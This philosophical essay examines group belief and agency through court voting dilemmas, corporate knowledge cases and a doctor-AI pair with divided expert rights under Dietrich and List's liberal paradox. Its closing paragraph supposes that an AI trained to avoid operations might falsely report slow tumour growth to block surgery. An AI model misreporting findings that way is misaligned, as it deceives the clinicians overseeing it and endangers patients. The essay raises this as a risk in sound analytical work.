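Most of the justices accepted the precedent and most thought it covered the case, but the Court did not follow it. Cohen found eleven such decisions before 2010. Pettit's political party would have let its earlier resolution settle the new question. No procedure forced the Court to do the same, because the justices never voted on whether to accept the precedent or whether it covered the case, and nobody had to resolve the conflict between the answers.

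Individualists can fairly cite *Hein* as a case in which the result is simply a count of votes, but it doesn't follow that social science has no need of group minds, as the manuscript concludes. A fairer test would be to study an organisation that votes on reasons, or that sends inconsistent decisions back for revision, and see whether outsiders can predict its conduct better from its official position than from its members' opinions.

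### Keeping both sets of votes

*Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* (Rich and Knowlton 2025) argues that courts do not face the discursive dilemma in its standard form because they don't have to choose between reasons and conclusions. When a city council decides whether to close a road, it produces a single decision, and its members' votes on the reasons have no further effect. A court's vote on the outcome settles the dispute between the parties, while its written opinions answer legal questions that will matter in later cases. If different majorities support the outcome and the legal answers, the court can preserve both.

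Most of the examples come from Canada. In *R v. Tutton* (1989), three of the nine judges who heard the appeal took no part in the judgment, and the other six split evenly on the outcome, so the lower court's decision stood. Lawyers still cite the case, and law schools teach it, for the judges' views on when carelessness amounts to a crime. When Canadian courts look for a majority on an issue, they may count the views of judges who dissented on the outcome, whereas the American rule usually counts only judges on the winning side.

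Rich and Knowlton contrast courts, which have to give the parties an answer, with legislatures, which need not act when they are divided. If three parties in a parliament disagree about hospital funding and none has a majority, two of them must compromise or the law stays as it is. Suppose instead that a hospital in a large city sues for more money, and nine judges disagree about what the statute requires. Four think it guarantees more funding to hospitals in populous areas, two think it guarantees more to every hospital, and three think it guarantees nothing. The hospital wins six to three without any compromise among the judges, who leave the claims of smaller hospitals undecided.

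A divided court can order that a lawsuit go ahead while leaving on record a set of views that would have stopped it. The order and the views have different uses, so the conflict between them doesn't immediately prevent the court from acting.

But it may prevent someone else from acting. After *Tidewater*, another company from the District could sue in Maryland and point out that five justices had upheld the Act. Its opponent could answer that seven justices denied that the District was a state and six denied that Article I was enough. The trial judge could not accept both arguments, because he or she would have to either let the suit proceed or dismiss it. Later courts disagreed about which votes to follow, which suggests that the Supreme Court had passed its dilemma on to them.

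Rich and Knowlton concede that on one reading the inconsistency remains, and claim only that it is less serious for a court than for other groups. In List and Pettit's terms, the court still has to choose between following its members on every question and being consistent. It has chosen to follow its members, and can tolerate the inconsistency because other courts will deal with many of the consequences.

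Rich and Knowlton still think courts are probably group agents, because courts form group-level intentions and persist when their members change. But their account weakens List and Pettit's main reason for thinking a group's attitudes are hard to reduce to those of its members. If a court adopts the majority's answer to each question separately, anyone can work out its view on a question by counting the judges on each side.

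## Companies that believe or know what no employee does

The court, the employee-owned company and the party each came into conflict with their members by voting on linked questions. Companies rarely vote this way, but a company might still come to hold an attitude that no employee has, either by adopting a position regardless of what its staff privately think or by combining pieces of knowledge that different employees hold.

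### Policies and practices

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French traced a company's intentions to its "internal decision structure". This consists of an organisation chart showing who may decide what, and rules, mostly in company policy, for recognising when a decision is the company's own. When the right people decide something in line with policy, the same event has two correct descriptions, such as "three executives raised their hands" and "a car maker bought one of its suppliers".

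The two descriptions can involve different reasons. Suppose one executive voted for the purchase to earn a bonus, another to please a friend, and the third to get home early. Their report recommended the purchase as a way to secure parts, a priority under company policy. On French's account, the company bought the supplier to secure parts, although none of the three voted for that reason. But the analysts who wrote the report may well have believed its reasoning, so somebody in the company probably did hold that reason. A stated policy can also be a pretence. If the company shut the supplier's factories a month later, we would doubt that it had wanted the parts.

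Kendy Hess argues in *The Free Will of Corporations* (2014) and other papers that a company can have commitments that nobody decided on. They are built into its structure and habits of work, and they guide employees who may not share them. For example, a delivery firm might pay its drivers by the parcel, fine them for lateness and keep no record of near misses. Even if different managers introduced these rules at different times, and all of them sincerely put safety first, the drivers will hurry whenever speed and safety conflict.

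A sceptic can say that the drivers hurry because they want their pay, and that the firm's preference for speed is only a by-product of what individuals do, like a stampede. Whether this is right depends on how the firm responds to obstacles. If roadworks delay the vans and the firm's routines respond by adding drivers and shortening breaks, then the firm, unlike a stampede, is finding new means to the same end. Otherwise, it just has badly designed incentives.

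In *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, Piovarchy (2023) describes a company, ACME, whose founders designed its decision procedure to exclude any reason that favours the environment. ACME destroys the forest around a village in the Amazon and pollutes the groundwater. Its present employees might all care about the villagers, but the procedure gives them no way to raise the matter. Piovarchy thinks the villagers can fairly blame ACME itself, even once they understand that it could not have decided otherwise, because its conduct reflects an objectionable judgment about what counts as a reason. The founders, whom one could blame instead, may have left long ago, but the judgment still shapes what the company does.

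Some philosophers think that large companies are nearly always this independent of their staff. In *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, Lewis-Martin (2022) argues that employees' attitudes generally don't matter to a corporation's overall goals, and points out that nothing fundamental changed at Apple when Steve Jobs died. This shows that Apple's goals didn't depend on Jobs, but his successors may have shared them, so it doesn't show that nobody at Apple held those goals.

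### Joint commitment

Gilbert's account begins with groups that are smaller and less formal than companies. In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), she argues against the summative account, which holds that a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* attributes the summative account to Quinton.

One of Gilbert's favourite examples is a poetry club. As Kocourek retells it, the members try to agree on an assessment of the poem they have read at the end of each meeting. Somebody proposes a reading, others comment, and eventually one interpretation prevails because nobody objects to letting it stand. One member may have kept quiet out of politeness and another because it was late, and the person who proposed the reading may only have been trying it out. Gilbert holds that the club now believes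 this is the right way to read the poem, even if no member does.

A joint commitment makes it the club's belief. In Gilbert's formula, which Townsend quotes in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015), people collectively believe something if and only if they are jointly committed to believing it "as a body". On club business, each member has to speak and act as if the club were a single believer with that view. No member can cancel the commitment alone. If a member says at the next meeting that the reading was nonsense, the others can object, but they could not object if the member said, "personally, I was never convinced".

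In *Group belief*, a short essay published by Oxford University Press, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a philosophy department with one graduate place left. After hours of discussion, the department agrees that Jane Smith is the most qualified candidate, though none of its members believes this. They all think she is the candidate the university's administration is most likely to approve. But the department announces that she is the best, defends the claim to administrators and works hard to recruit her. The simplest explanation of its conduct seems to be that it believes what it says.

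If this is right, a group can hold a belief that no member holds, even if the group hasn't voted on any reasons. But the case does little to support List and Pettit's claim of irreducibility, because the department's belief matches what its members have accepted, as in Sylvan's objection.

The department also may not have a belief at all. Townsend says that Gilbert's talk of a commitment to "doing something as a body" suggests that the result is not genuine belief. A barrister can accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. *When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, notes that acceptance does commit people to acting as if the proposition were true. People can accept a proposition because it is useful, but most philosophers think that nobody can decide to believe something for that reason. A review of Lackey's *The Epistemology of Groups* lists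 this among the main objections to joint acceptance accounts.

### Beliefs and lies

The department told administrators something none of its members believed, apparently to get a candidate approved. Many people would call that a lie, and Lackey thinks joint acceptance accounts cannot explain how groups lie.

Lackey's main example is a lightly fictionalised version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. All the directors believe the scientific evidence that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they jointly accept, as the company's official position, that smoking is neither very addictive nor harmful, and say so in its advertising. On the usual definition, lying means stating something you believe is false, with the intent to deceive. But if joint acceptance is enough for group belief, Philip Morris believes its own advertisements and is not lying.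 At the 94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society in 2020, Lackey extended the objection to group "bullshit", talk produced without concern for whether it is true. If the members can make something the group's belief at will, the group's bullshit will count as belief too.

Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, accepts that, on these accounts, Philip Morris is not lying, and tries to explain why it still seems so blameworthy. If the scientific studies are part of the company's evidence, it is at fault for believing something that its own evidence contradicts. If the directors have also jointly accepted that the studies are unreliable, the company's beliefs are consistent, but it lacks evidence that a tobacco company ought to have. Either way, it is to blame for a mistake about the facts. Groups can still lie on this view, by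 jointly accepting one thing and announcing the opposite.

This explains why the company deserves blame, but the blame seems to be for the wrong thing. The directors know the advertisements are false and want smokers to believe them. A smoker who found this out would complain of being deceived, and would hardly be satisfied to hear that the company had handled its evidence badly.

Functionalists can instead deny that the directors' agreement settles what the company believes. To find out, one would have to look at what the company does when no customer is watching, such as whether it sets money aside for lawsuits over lung cancer. If it assumes in its internal decisions that smoking kills, then it believes this, and its advertisements are lies. The same test applies to the philosophy department's claim that Jane Smith is the strongest candidate. If the department gives her its best scholarship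 once the administrators have approved her, it is treating her as the strongest candidate. If it drops the claim as soon as she is admitted, it probably never believed it.

### How many members have to believe it?

Lackey's own account ties group belief more closely to the members. As Pettigrew words it in a blog post, *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), a group believes something if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their reasons for believing it, added together, are not substantially incoherent. The operative members are those with a say in the group's decisions. Schwengerer's example is Apple, where a few people at the top are operative members and the staff of a local shop are not.

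On this account, Philip Morris believes that smoking is dangerous, because its directors do, and it lies when it denies the danger. But the department does not believe that Jane Smith is the best candidate. No company can believe something that all its operative members reject, though it could believe something that most of its staff have never thought about.

Pettigrew's *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2022), which grew out of the post, offers counterexamples to accounts of this kind. In one, 100 testers at a factory watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through 100 safety tests. Each tester believes that the batch passed every test but one, a different one for each tester. So no tester believes that the batch is safe, although for each test, 99 testers believe that the batch passed it. Pettigrew thinks the group believes that the batch is safe, as the premise-based procedure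 would imply. Taken together, the testers' observations strongly support that conclusion. But if the factory has no procedure for combining them, and ships nothing until a tester signs for the whole batch, the sharpeners will stay in the warehouse. It is then hard to see in what sense the group believes they are safe.

Pettigrew uses another example against Lackey's second condition. In it, all the scientists in a field accept the same theory. Half accept it because they think it simpler than its rival and care most about simplicity. The other half think it less simple but better at explaining things, and care most about that. Their reasons contradict one another, so on Lackey's account the community does not believe the theory, although it funds research that assumes the theory is true and teaches it in its textbooks. Lackey holds that a belief with such incoherent support could play no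 part in the group's deliberations. Pettigrew replies that the scientists could easily appeal to the belief when choosing whom to invite to a conference.

Shokri, in an article forthcoming in *Dialogue*, explains a group's belief by a slightly different belief that its members hold. On this account, most members must believe that the proposition is true given certain considerations that matter to the group, and that most of the others believe this too. The philosophers might all believe that Jane Smith is the best candidate given what the administration will accept. The department would then have a belief that no member holds without qualification, but the members' own beliefs would fully explain it.

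Pettigrew concludes, more radically, that sentences about what a group believes have so many possible meanings that we should stop using them. In the tobacco case, we can instead say that the directors knew smoking was dangerous and agreed to tell the public otherwise. That is all a smoker needs to know, and it leaves open whether the company had a belief of its own.

### A bank that knew the sum of what its employees knew

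Companies can also seem to know something because different employees each know a part of it. The best-known legal statement of this idea comes from a federal appeals judge, Bownes (1987), in *United States v. Bank of New England*. American banks had to file a report whenever a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough made 31 such withdrawals at one branch of the Bank of New England. Each time, he handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received all the cash at once. The bank reported none of them until May 1985, after a grand jury had subpoenaed it.

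Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two head tellers. All three individuals were acquitted, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts of wilfully failing to file a report.

The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew whatever any one employee had learned in the course of work, and that its knowledge was also "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three. To convict, the jury also had to find that the bank had acted wilfully, either because an employee had done so or because the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

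The bank appealed, arguing that the instruction allowed a jury to convict a company merely for having poor internal communications. Bownes rejected this and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". Large companies divide knowledge among departments, so without such a rule they could plead innocence whenever no single employee knew all the relevant facts.

Some employees probably did know all the relevant facts, so the case is a weaker example of collective knowledge than its reputation suggests. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers, Patricia Murphy, knew that McDonough's withdrawals had to be reported, and once chose not to report one because he was "a good customer". The bank had also sent an internal memo instructing every branch manager and head teller to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. The jury could have found that the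 bank knew its duty without combining what different employees knew.

Suppose employee A knows that the bank must report large withdrawals, B knows that several cheques cashed together count as one withdrawal, and C knows that a customer has just cashed three cheques for $12,000 in all. Together these facts mean the bank must file a report, but nobody has worked this out. If a computer system collects the three facts and files the report, the bank has acted on a conclusion that no employee reached, and a functionalist can reasonably say that it knew. If the three employees never speak and no report is filed, the bank behaves exactly like an organisation that doesn't know. Yet the jury instruction, which pools what employees know, would attribute the same knowledge to the bank in both cases.

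Pooling avoids the discursive dilemma only because it is restricted to knowledge. Whatever people know is true, and truths cannot contradict one another, so pooled knowledge is always consistent, while pooled beliefs may not be. Bownes allowed that some of the bank's staff may have wrongly thought that McDonough's cheques were separate transactions, but held that the bank knew otherwise. The doctrine leaves out employees' mistaken beliefs. A real agent cannot leave out its own mistaken beliefs, because they guide its conduct as much as its knowledge does.

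### How courts have limited the doctrine

Pooled knowledge therefore looks more like a rule about what a company ought to have known than a description of its mind. The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, took a similar view in a case about the contractor SAIC. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired SAIC for impartial advice on recycling radioactive material. SAIC also had business relationships with companies involved in that recycling, and the government sued it for fraud under the False Claims Act. The trial judge told the jury to combine everything the employees knew "into one collective pool of information". The jury found against SAIC, which had to pay almost $2 million in damages, tripled under the Act, and $577,500 in penalties.

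The D.C. Circuit threw out the fraud verdict and sent the case back. The jury instruction had allowed jurors to find that SAIC knowingly made false claims even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting relationships, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court thought this would punish companies for honest mistakes. It quoted another appeals court's earlier objection to proving fraud from scraps of "innocent" knowledge held by people who had never been in contact.

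The court had already ruled in 1996 that several employees' negligent acts do not add up to a wrongful intention on the company's part. In 2009, in a case against the real Philip Morris, it doubted that one could infer a company's intention to defraud merely from public statements that contradicted what its employees collectively knew. Lackey's directors would not escape on this ground, since each knows the truth and they agree to hide it.

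None of this overturned Bownes's ruling, which came from a different appeals court. The D.C. Circuit distinguished it partly by saying that the bank's guilt had depended on the wrongful intent of particular employees. But the jury could also convict the bank for its indifference as an organisation. The trial judge had told jurors to assess this by considering how the bank informed its staff of the law, checked that they complied, and responded to new information. These facts concern how the bank used what its employees knew, so they are better evidence that it had an attitude of its own than the sum of their knowledge is.

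Similarly, the D.C. Circuit still lets a jury find that a contractor acted with deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if the contractor's structure prevents it from learning that its claims are false. The court also said that the jury could have found against SAIC based on what individual employees knew. So in neither case did the outcome clearly depend on knowledge that no employee had.

### What people say about groups

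People other than judges also say that a group knows something its members don't. In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) gave short stories to 116 students and staff at Yale. In one, an organisation builds a space shuttle, with different people working on the software, the exterior and the fuel, and nobody working on everything. In another, some members of a community association want punk at an event and hate classical music, while others want classical and dislike punk, so the association chooses classic rock.

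The researchers asked some participants whether the group had a certain attitude, such as preferring classic rock to all other music. They asked others whether any member had it, and the rest whether each member did. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("no") to 7 ("yes"). Those asked about the group agreed significantly more than those asked about any member or each member, and their average was clearly above the midpoint. Which question people received accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in their answers.

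In other stories, participants were much readier to ascribe an attitude to a group's members than to the group itself. In one of these, the members of a group that campaigns against the death penalty set up a separate society, with exactly the same membership, to discuss American history. Participants evidently did not treat a group's attitudes as a simple summary of its members' attitudes.

Each participant answered only one kind of question, so the study does not show that a person asked both kinds would say the association has a preference that none of its members has. The shuttle story also concerns know-how, which people may attribute to a team more readily than they would a belief.

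In a second experiment, 19 people read 180 statements in a brain scanner. Some were about a person, such as a man who was sure that rutabaga production was falling. Others attributed the same thought to a company, United Food Corp., and the rest gave similar information without mentioning anybody's thoughts. Jenkins and colleagues looked at three regions that respond when people think about minds: the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the right temporo-parietal junction. They located these in each participant with a separate task, which compared stories about beliefs with stories about things such as outdated photographs. All three regions responded more to the statements about people and companies than to the others, and the responses to people and companies did not differ significantly (p = 0.5, 0.15 and 0.93).

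The participants also predicted behaviour, such as whether the man or the company would recall contaminated asparagus or cover up the problem. These questions contained no words for mental states, but the researchers again found no significant difference between people and companies. The right temporo-parietal junction, the region most closely linked to thinking about beliefs, barely responded to either.

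The experiment had only 19 participants, so it could easily have missed a small difference. Jenkins and colleagues also acknowledge that participants who read about a company may have been thinking of its employees, even though the statements didn't mention any.

Even if the two responses matched perfectly, that would be evidence about the people in the scanner, not about companies. United Food Corp. is fictional, as are the characters in the stories the researchers used to locate the three regions, and nobody concludes from the brain's response to a fictional character that the character has a mind. A realist who relies on Dennett needs evidence that treating companies as agents leads to correct predictions, but the experiment measured only how people make them.

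The findings do bear on what people mean when they talk about groups. If Quinton were right that such talk is about the members, the Yale participants should have given similar answers about the association and about its members. An eliminativist can accept this evidence and conclude that people who talk about what companies want often mean something beyond what the employees want, and that they are mistaken.

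## A doctor and an AI with divided authority

A group of two, the smallest possible, can deadlock on a question that a group of three would settle by majority vote. Suppose a doctor and an AI system must judge together whether a patient's tumour is growing fast. The AI's answer is yes and the doctor's is no, so "the tumour is fast-growing" and its negation have one supporter each. A rule that treats both members alike and all propositions alike must therefore either accept both, which makes the pair contradict itself, or accept neither, which leaves the pair without an answer.

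The three judges' votes produced a conflict only because their questions were linked. A pair needs just one question and one disagreement.

To answer every question, the pair has to give up one kind of equal treatment. It could let the doctor decide everything, but then its judgments would just be the doctor's. It could set a default, such as answering "no" unless both members say yes. This treats the members equally, but whenever they disagreed about a scan, the pair would conclude that the tumour was slow-growing, even if the AI was much better at reading scans. To use what each member knows best, the pair has to divide authority, so that the AI settles some questions and the doctor settles others. Dietrich and List call this kind of authority an expert right.

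### Doing the work and having the authority

An AI can do much of the work in a hospital without having expert rights. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes radiologists who read head scans with an AI's help and may accept, ignore or override its output. If the doctor can override every answer, the AI is an adviser, and the pair has no judgments except the doctor's.

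Many people seem to want authority divided between humans and AI. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) often described arrangements in which an AI would complete large parts of a task while a human kept authority at the important decision points. A job title can leave an AI's authority unclear. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that a team may call one of its AI systems the "critic" without saying whether it can stop the work when it finds a problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include the transfer of authority as well as tasks.

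Some authority has already moved from doctors to AI. The Berlin company Vara announced on 2 September 2026 that it had received European certification for an AI that reports some breast scans as normal by itself, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* explains that no radiologist reads the scans the AI classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. Vara says around 97 per cent of screening images turn out normal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the first state-approved American programme in which an AI may legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions.

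Vara's AI has the final say only when it classifies a scan as normal, and it sends every other scan to a radiologist. It cannot disagree with a radiologist about a scan it has cleared, because no radiologist has looked at it. A pair runs into trouble when both members have opinions about the same patient and each has the final say on a different part of the decision.

### Surgery that both members reject

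Suppose the doctor and the AI must answer three questions: whether the tumour is fast-growing, whether surgery should be the aim if it is, and whether surgery should be the aim for this patient. The second question is about treatment policy, so either answer to it is compatible with any view of this tumour. Anyone who answers yes to the first two must answer yes to the third. Every other combination of answers is consistent, since there might be another reason to operate on a slow-growing tumour.

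The hospital gives the AI the right to settle how fast the tumour is growing, because the AI reads scans well. It gives the doctor the right to settle the policy, which depends on what patients can endure and care about. Neither has a special right to settle the third question, which is about surgery, but the hospital assumes that if the two agree on it, their agreement should stand.

| | Fast-growing? | If so, surgery? | Surgery? |
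|---|---|---|---|
| AI | yes | no | no |
| Doctor | no | yes | no |
| Pair | yes (AI's right) | yes (doctor's right) | yes, by logic; no, by agreement |

The AI judges that the tumour is fast-growing but that such tumours respond better to drugs than to surgery. The doctor would operate on a fast-growing tumour but thinks this one is slow-growing. Each holds consistent views, and both reject surgery. But if the pair respects the AI's expert right to judge how fast the tumour is growing and the doctor's expert right to judge how to treat a fast-growing one, it is committed to surgery.

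This case applies a result from Dietrich and List's *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, which was published in 2008 and first circulated in an earlier version in 2004. Their example is a committee considering global warming. Half of its members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold, and the other half are experts on whether emissions above it would cause warming. Each half answers yes to its own question and no to the other half's. Because each half has the right to decide its own question, the committee accepts both premises, although every member denies that there will be warming. Dietrich and List note in the first version that the experts' rights overturn a unanimous opinion that the experts themselves share.

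The three employees who voted on a pay cut needed three premises to reach a decision that all of them rejected. The doctor and the AI need only two, because they jointly accept a premise if the one with authority over it does.

If each member can hold any of the seven consistent sets of answers, there are 49 possible combinations, and nine of them commit the pair to surgery. Both members favour surgery in four of the nine, one member does in another four, and both oppose it only in the combination in the table. As with the employees' votes, these proportions are weak evidence of how often the conflict would occur in practice. They do show that dividing authority usually produces a decision that at least one member supports.

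### Why no rule can rule it out

The name "liberal paradox" comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who proved in 1970 that individual rights can conflict with the principle that society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. Dietrich and List extend this to judgments on linked propositions. They ask for a rule that meets four conditions:

- Universal domain: as in List and Pettit's theorem, members may hold any complete and consistent views.
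- Minimal rights: at least two members each have the right to settle at least one question, whichever way they answer it.
- Unanimity: if every member accepts a proposition, so does the group.
- Consistency: the propositions the group accepts can all be true together.

No rule meets all four if the questions are connected. Dietrich and List call two propositions connected if some answer to one and some answer to the other are each consistent with the same further judgments, but the two answers together are not. In the hospital, the policy of operating on fast-growing tumours is compatible with "the tumour is fast-growing" and with "surgery should not be the aim", but nobody can consistently accept all three.

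The proof uses this definition to construct a conflict. Let p be an answer to a question the first member has the right to settle, and q an answer to a question the second has the right to settle. Because the questions are connected, we can choose p and q so that some set of further judgments, Y, is compatible with each of them separately but not with both together.

1. Let the first member accept p and everything in Y, and let the second accept q and everything in Y. If there are other members, let each hold one of these two positions. All of them are consistent, so the rule has to handle this case.
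2. The group must accept p, because the first member has the right to settle it, and q, because the second does.
3. The group must also accept everything in Y, because every member accepts it.
4. The group has then accepted p, q and Y, which cannot all be true.

In the hospital example, p is the AI's finding, q is the doctor's policy and Y is the rejection of surgery. Dietrich and List also prove the converse, that if the agenda contains two questions that are not connected, a rule can give one member a right over the first and another member a right over the second while meeting all the conditions.

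Their theorem does not assume anonymity or systematicity, the conditions that made an ordinary vote impossible for the pair. By dividing authority, the pair avoids the earlier impossibility but faces this one. The theorem also does not require the group to answer every question, so leaving some matters open is not enough to avoid it.

The same conflict arises between subgroups, such as a board of cancer specialists and a set of AI systems, even if each subgroup can use its right only when its members agree. *Expert Classification Aggregation* (2024) proves a similar theorem for groups that sort objects into categories. AI systems often report a probability instead of a yes or no, but Frederik Herzberg (2017) showed that expert rights and unanimity also conflict when a group combines probabilities.

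### From beliefs to goals

So far the members' answers have been beliefs, including beliefs about what the aim should be. Dietrich and List also allow a reading in which accepting a proposition means wanting it to be true. Their proof depends only on which propositions are compatible, so it holds for goals as well.

They illustrate this with two people, Lewd and Prude, who each own a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd wants to read it and wants Prude to read it too, because imagining Prude's disgust would add to the fun. Prude would prefer that neither read it, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to know what Lewd has been exposed to. Both therefore want Prude to read the book if Lewd does. If each has the right to decide about their own reading, society's goals are that Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, which is the outcome both wanted to avoid.

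A doctor and an AI could be in the same position. Suppose the AI manages the hospital's beds, and its goal is for a patient to be admitted and have a biopsy this week. The doctor wants to put off both. If the AI has the final say on admissions and the doctor has the final say on biopsies, the pair's goal is to admit the patient without doing a biopsy, a goal that both members reject.

The tumour case is less straightforward because it mixes a question of fact with a question about aims. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) says it is "not at all clear" how groups should handle such mixtures, and mentions a proposal to do so in two steps. The simplest approach is to treat all three answers as beliefs. The pair then believes that it should aim for surgery, but it acquires that goal only if it also has a standing arrangement to pursue whatever it judges it should pursue, as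 Pettit's employees had.

### Does their agreement deserve respect?

The pair pursues surgery that both of its members oppose, which seems perverse, but they oppose it for incompatible reasons. The doctor objects only that the tumour is slow-growing. The AI denies this and objects only to the policy, which the doctor accepts.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement of this kind has no authority. He imagines a small, poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect the arrival of foreign goods and people to end a traditional way of life they consider backward. Others treasure that way of life and want the bridge because they think the neighbour will hardly notice them, so it will bring only a little convenience. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree. Mongin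 thinks it should not treat their unanimity as a reason to build, because the two groups' reasons conflict.

Mongin's argument weakens the case against surgery but does not supply a case for it. He says explicitly that spurious unanimity does not commit an observer to the opposite view. The case for surgery rests on the AI's authority on growth and the doctor's authority on policy, and someone who doubts that either deserves this authority can accept everything Mongin says and still refuse to operate. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) still uses the idea of spurious unanimity, describing two politicians who agree about a reform only because they differ in both their values and their beliefs.

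Whether surgery is the better choice also depends on how much more reliable each member is on their own question than on the other's. Suppose that surgery is right only if the tumour is fast-growing and the policy is correct, that each of these initially has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that all mistakes are independent. Suppose also that each member is right nine times in ten on their own question and six times in ten on the other's. Given their answers, the tumour's being fast-growing and the policy's being correct each have a probability of 6/7, so there is about a 73 per cent chance that surgery is right. If the members are right only seven times in ten on their own questions, that chance falls to 37 per cent. Dietrich and List leave the general question open, but in this example a small advantage in expertise is not enough to justify overruling both members.

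The doctor and the AI should also check whether they have told each other what they know. Mongin describes an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Anyone who draws a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one. If both report this to an observer, the observer can work out that both drew white, so both are wrong. They would see this too if they heard each other's reports. Similarly, if the doctor has not seen the AI's evidence of fast growth, the doctor may stop opposing surgery once the two have talked.

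### Ways out of the conflict

The hospital could decide that an expert right lapses whenever it leads to something both members reject. Dietrich and List mention this option, and most hospitals would probably choose it, treating the double rejection as a reason to reconsider. The pair would then not aim at surgery. To be consistent, it would also have to give up the AI's finding or the doctor's policy, or leave one of the two questions open.

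The other ways out keep the rights but change the members' opinions or the questions. The table applies each way out to the same tumour. A dash means that a member has no opinion.

| | AI: growth, policy, surgery | Doctor: growth, policy, surgery | Does the pair aim at surgery? | Who shares the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | yes, no, no | no, yes, no | yes, if the rights prevail | nobody; both reject it |
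| Doctor defers | yes, no, no | yes, yes, yes | yes | the doctor |
| AI suspends judgment | yes, –, – | no, yes, no | yes, by inference | nobody; the doctor rejects it |
| Both suspend judgment | yes, –, – | –, yes, – | yes, by inference | nobody; neither rejects it |

A member defers by adopting the other's opinion on the question the other has the right to settle. The doctor already accepts the policy, so a doctor who defers and comes to believe that the tumour is fast-growing has to accept surgery. If the AI defers on the policy instead, it has to accept surgery. Dietrich and List prove that one deferring member is always enough to prevent the conflict, because the group can adopt that member's judgments. But one member then holds the pair's goal, and the case was interesting because neither did.

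*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that doctors will be obliged to defer to machines wherever machines achieve better results for patients. That obligation might affect only what doctors do, not what they believe. A doctor can book the operating theatre because the rules give the AI final authority on growth, while still thinking that the AI has misread the scan. The doctor has then accepted the finding for practical purposes without believing it, and the pair is still pursuing a course that the doctor thinks is mistaken.

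Doctors may also defer at the wrong times. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar says that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". Some disregard an AI's suggestions and others rely on them too much.

A member suspends judgment by holding no opinions that could conflict with the other's use of their right. The AI, having found that the tumour is fast-growing, would take no view on the policy. It also could not reject surgery, because the doctor might accept the policy. The doctor, having accepted the policy, would likewise take no view on the tumour's growth and would leave the question of surgery open. Under the rule that Dietrich and List construct for such cases, the pair accepts both the finding and the policy, but the rule does not itself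 add surgery. The pair accepts surgery only if it also accepts what follows from its judgments.

If it does, it has a goal that neither member holds or rejects. This divergence is weaker than in the original case but more natural, since people who divide a task often have no opinion on the parts they leave to others. Something still has to combine the two answers. If hospital software combines them and books the operation, the pair has acted on a conclusion that neither member drew, much as the bank would have if a computer had collected its employees' knowledge and filed the report. If the doctor reads the AI's finding instead, he or she will draw the conclusion within seconds and share the goal.

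The conflict does not arise if one member suspends judgment. The third row of the table may be the most realistic, because an AI that only analyses scans has no opinion about treatment. The doctor still rejects surgery, but the pair has no unanimous view to overrule.

The last way to avoid the paradox is to give the members rights over questions that are not connected. If the AI decides whether one patient's tumour is fast-growing and the doctor decides whether another patient's wrist needs a cast, their answers cannot conflict. Dietrich and List compare this to people who each live on their own desert island, and say that such cases are rare. Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol describe a case allocation model that comes close, in which an AI handles some patients alone, a radiologist handles others, and the two share the rest. Different patients' results are mostly independent, though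 a shortage of beds could connect them. Their other two models split the work on a single patient into stages, with either the AI or the doctor going first. These stages are usually connected, so the paradox could return if the AI and the doctor each made the final decision on a stage.

### Who would carry out the surgery?

In the original case, the pair's commitment to surgery follows from one set of answers given on one afternoon. For a functionalist, it becomes a goal only if it guides what happens next, for example by leading someone to look for a slot on Tuesday if the theatre is full on Monday. The doctor and the AI both think the operation is a mistake, so neither has a medical reason to look. They might still look out of respect for the division of authority, like the payroll clerk who processes the pay cut. Or the hospital's booking system might keep searching until it finds a slot,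 but then it is less clear that the goal belongs to the pair rather than to the hospital.

Either member could also prevent the surgery by misreporting, because each controls one of the two premises and a single false answer is enough, as it was for the employees. The doctor could falsely say that fast-growing tumours do not call for an operation. An AI whose training rewarded it for avoiding operations might learn to falsely report slow growth.

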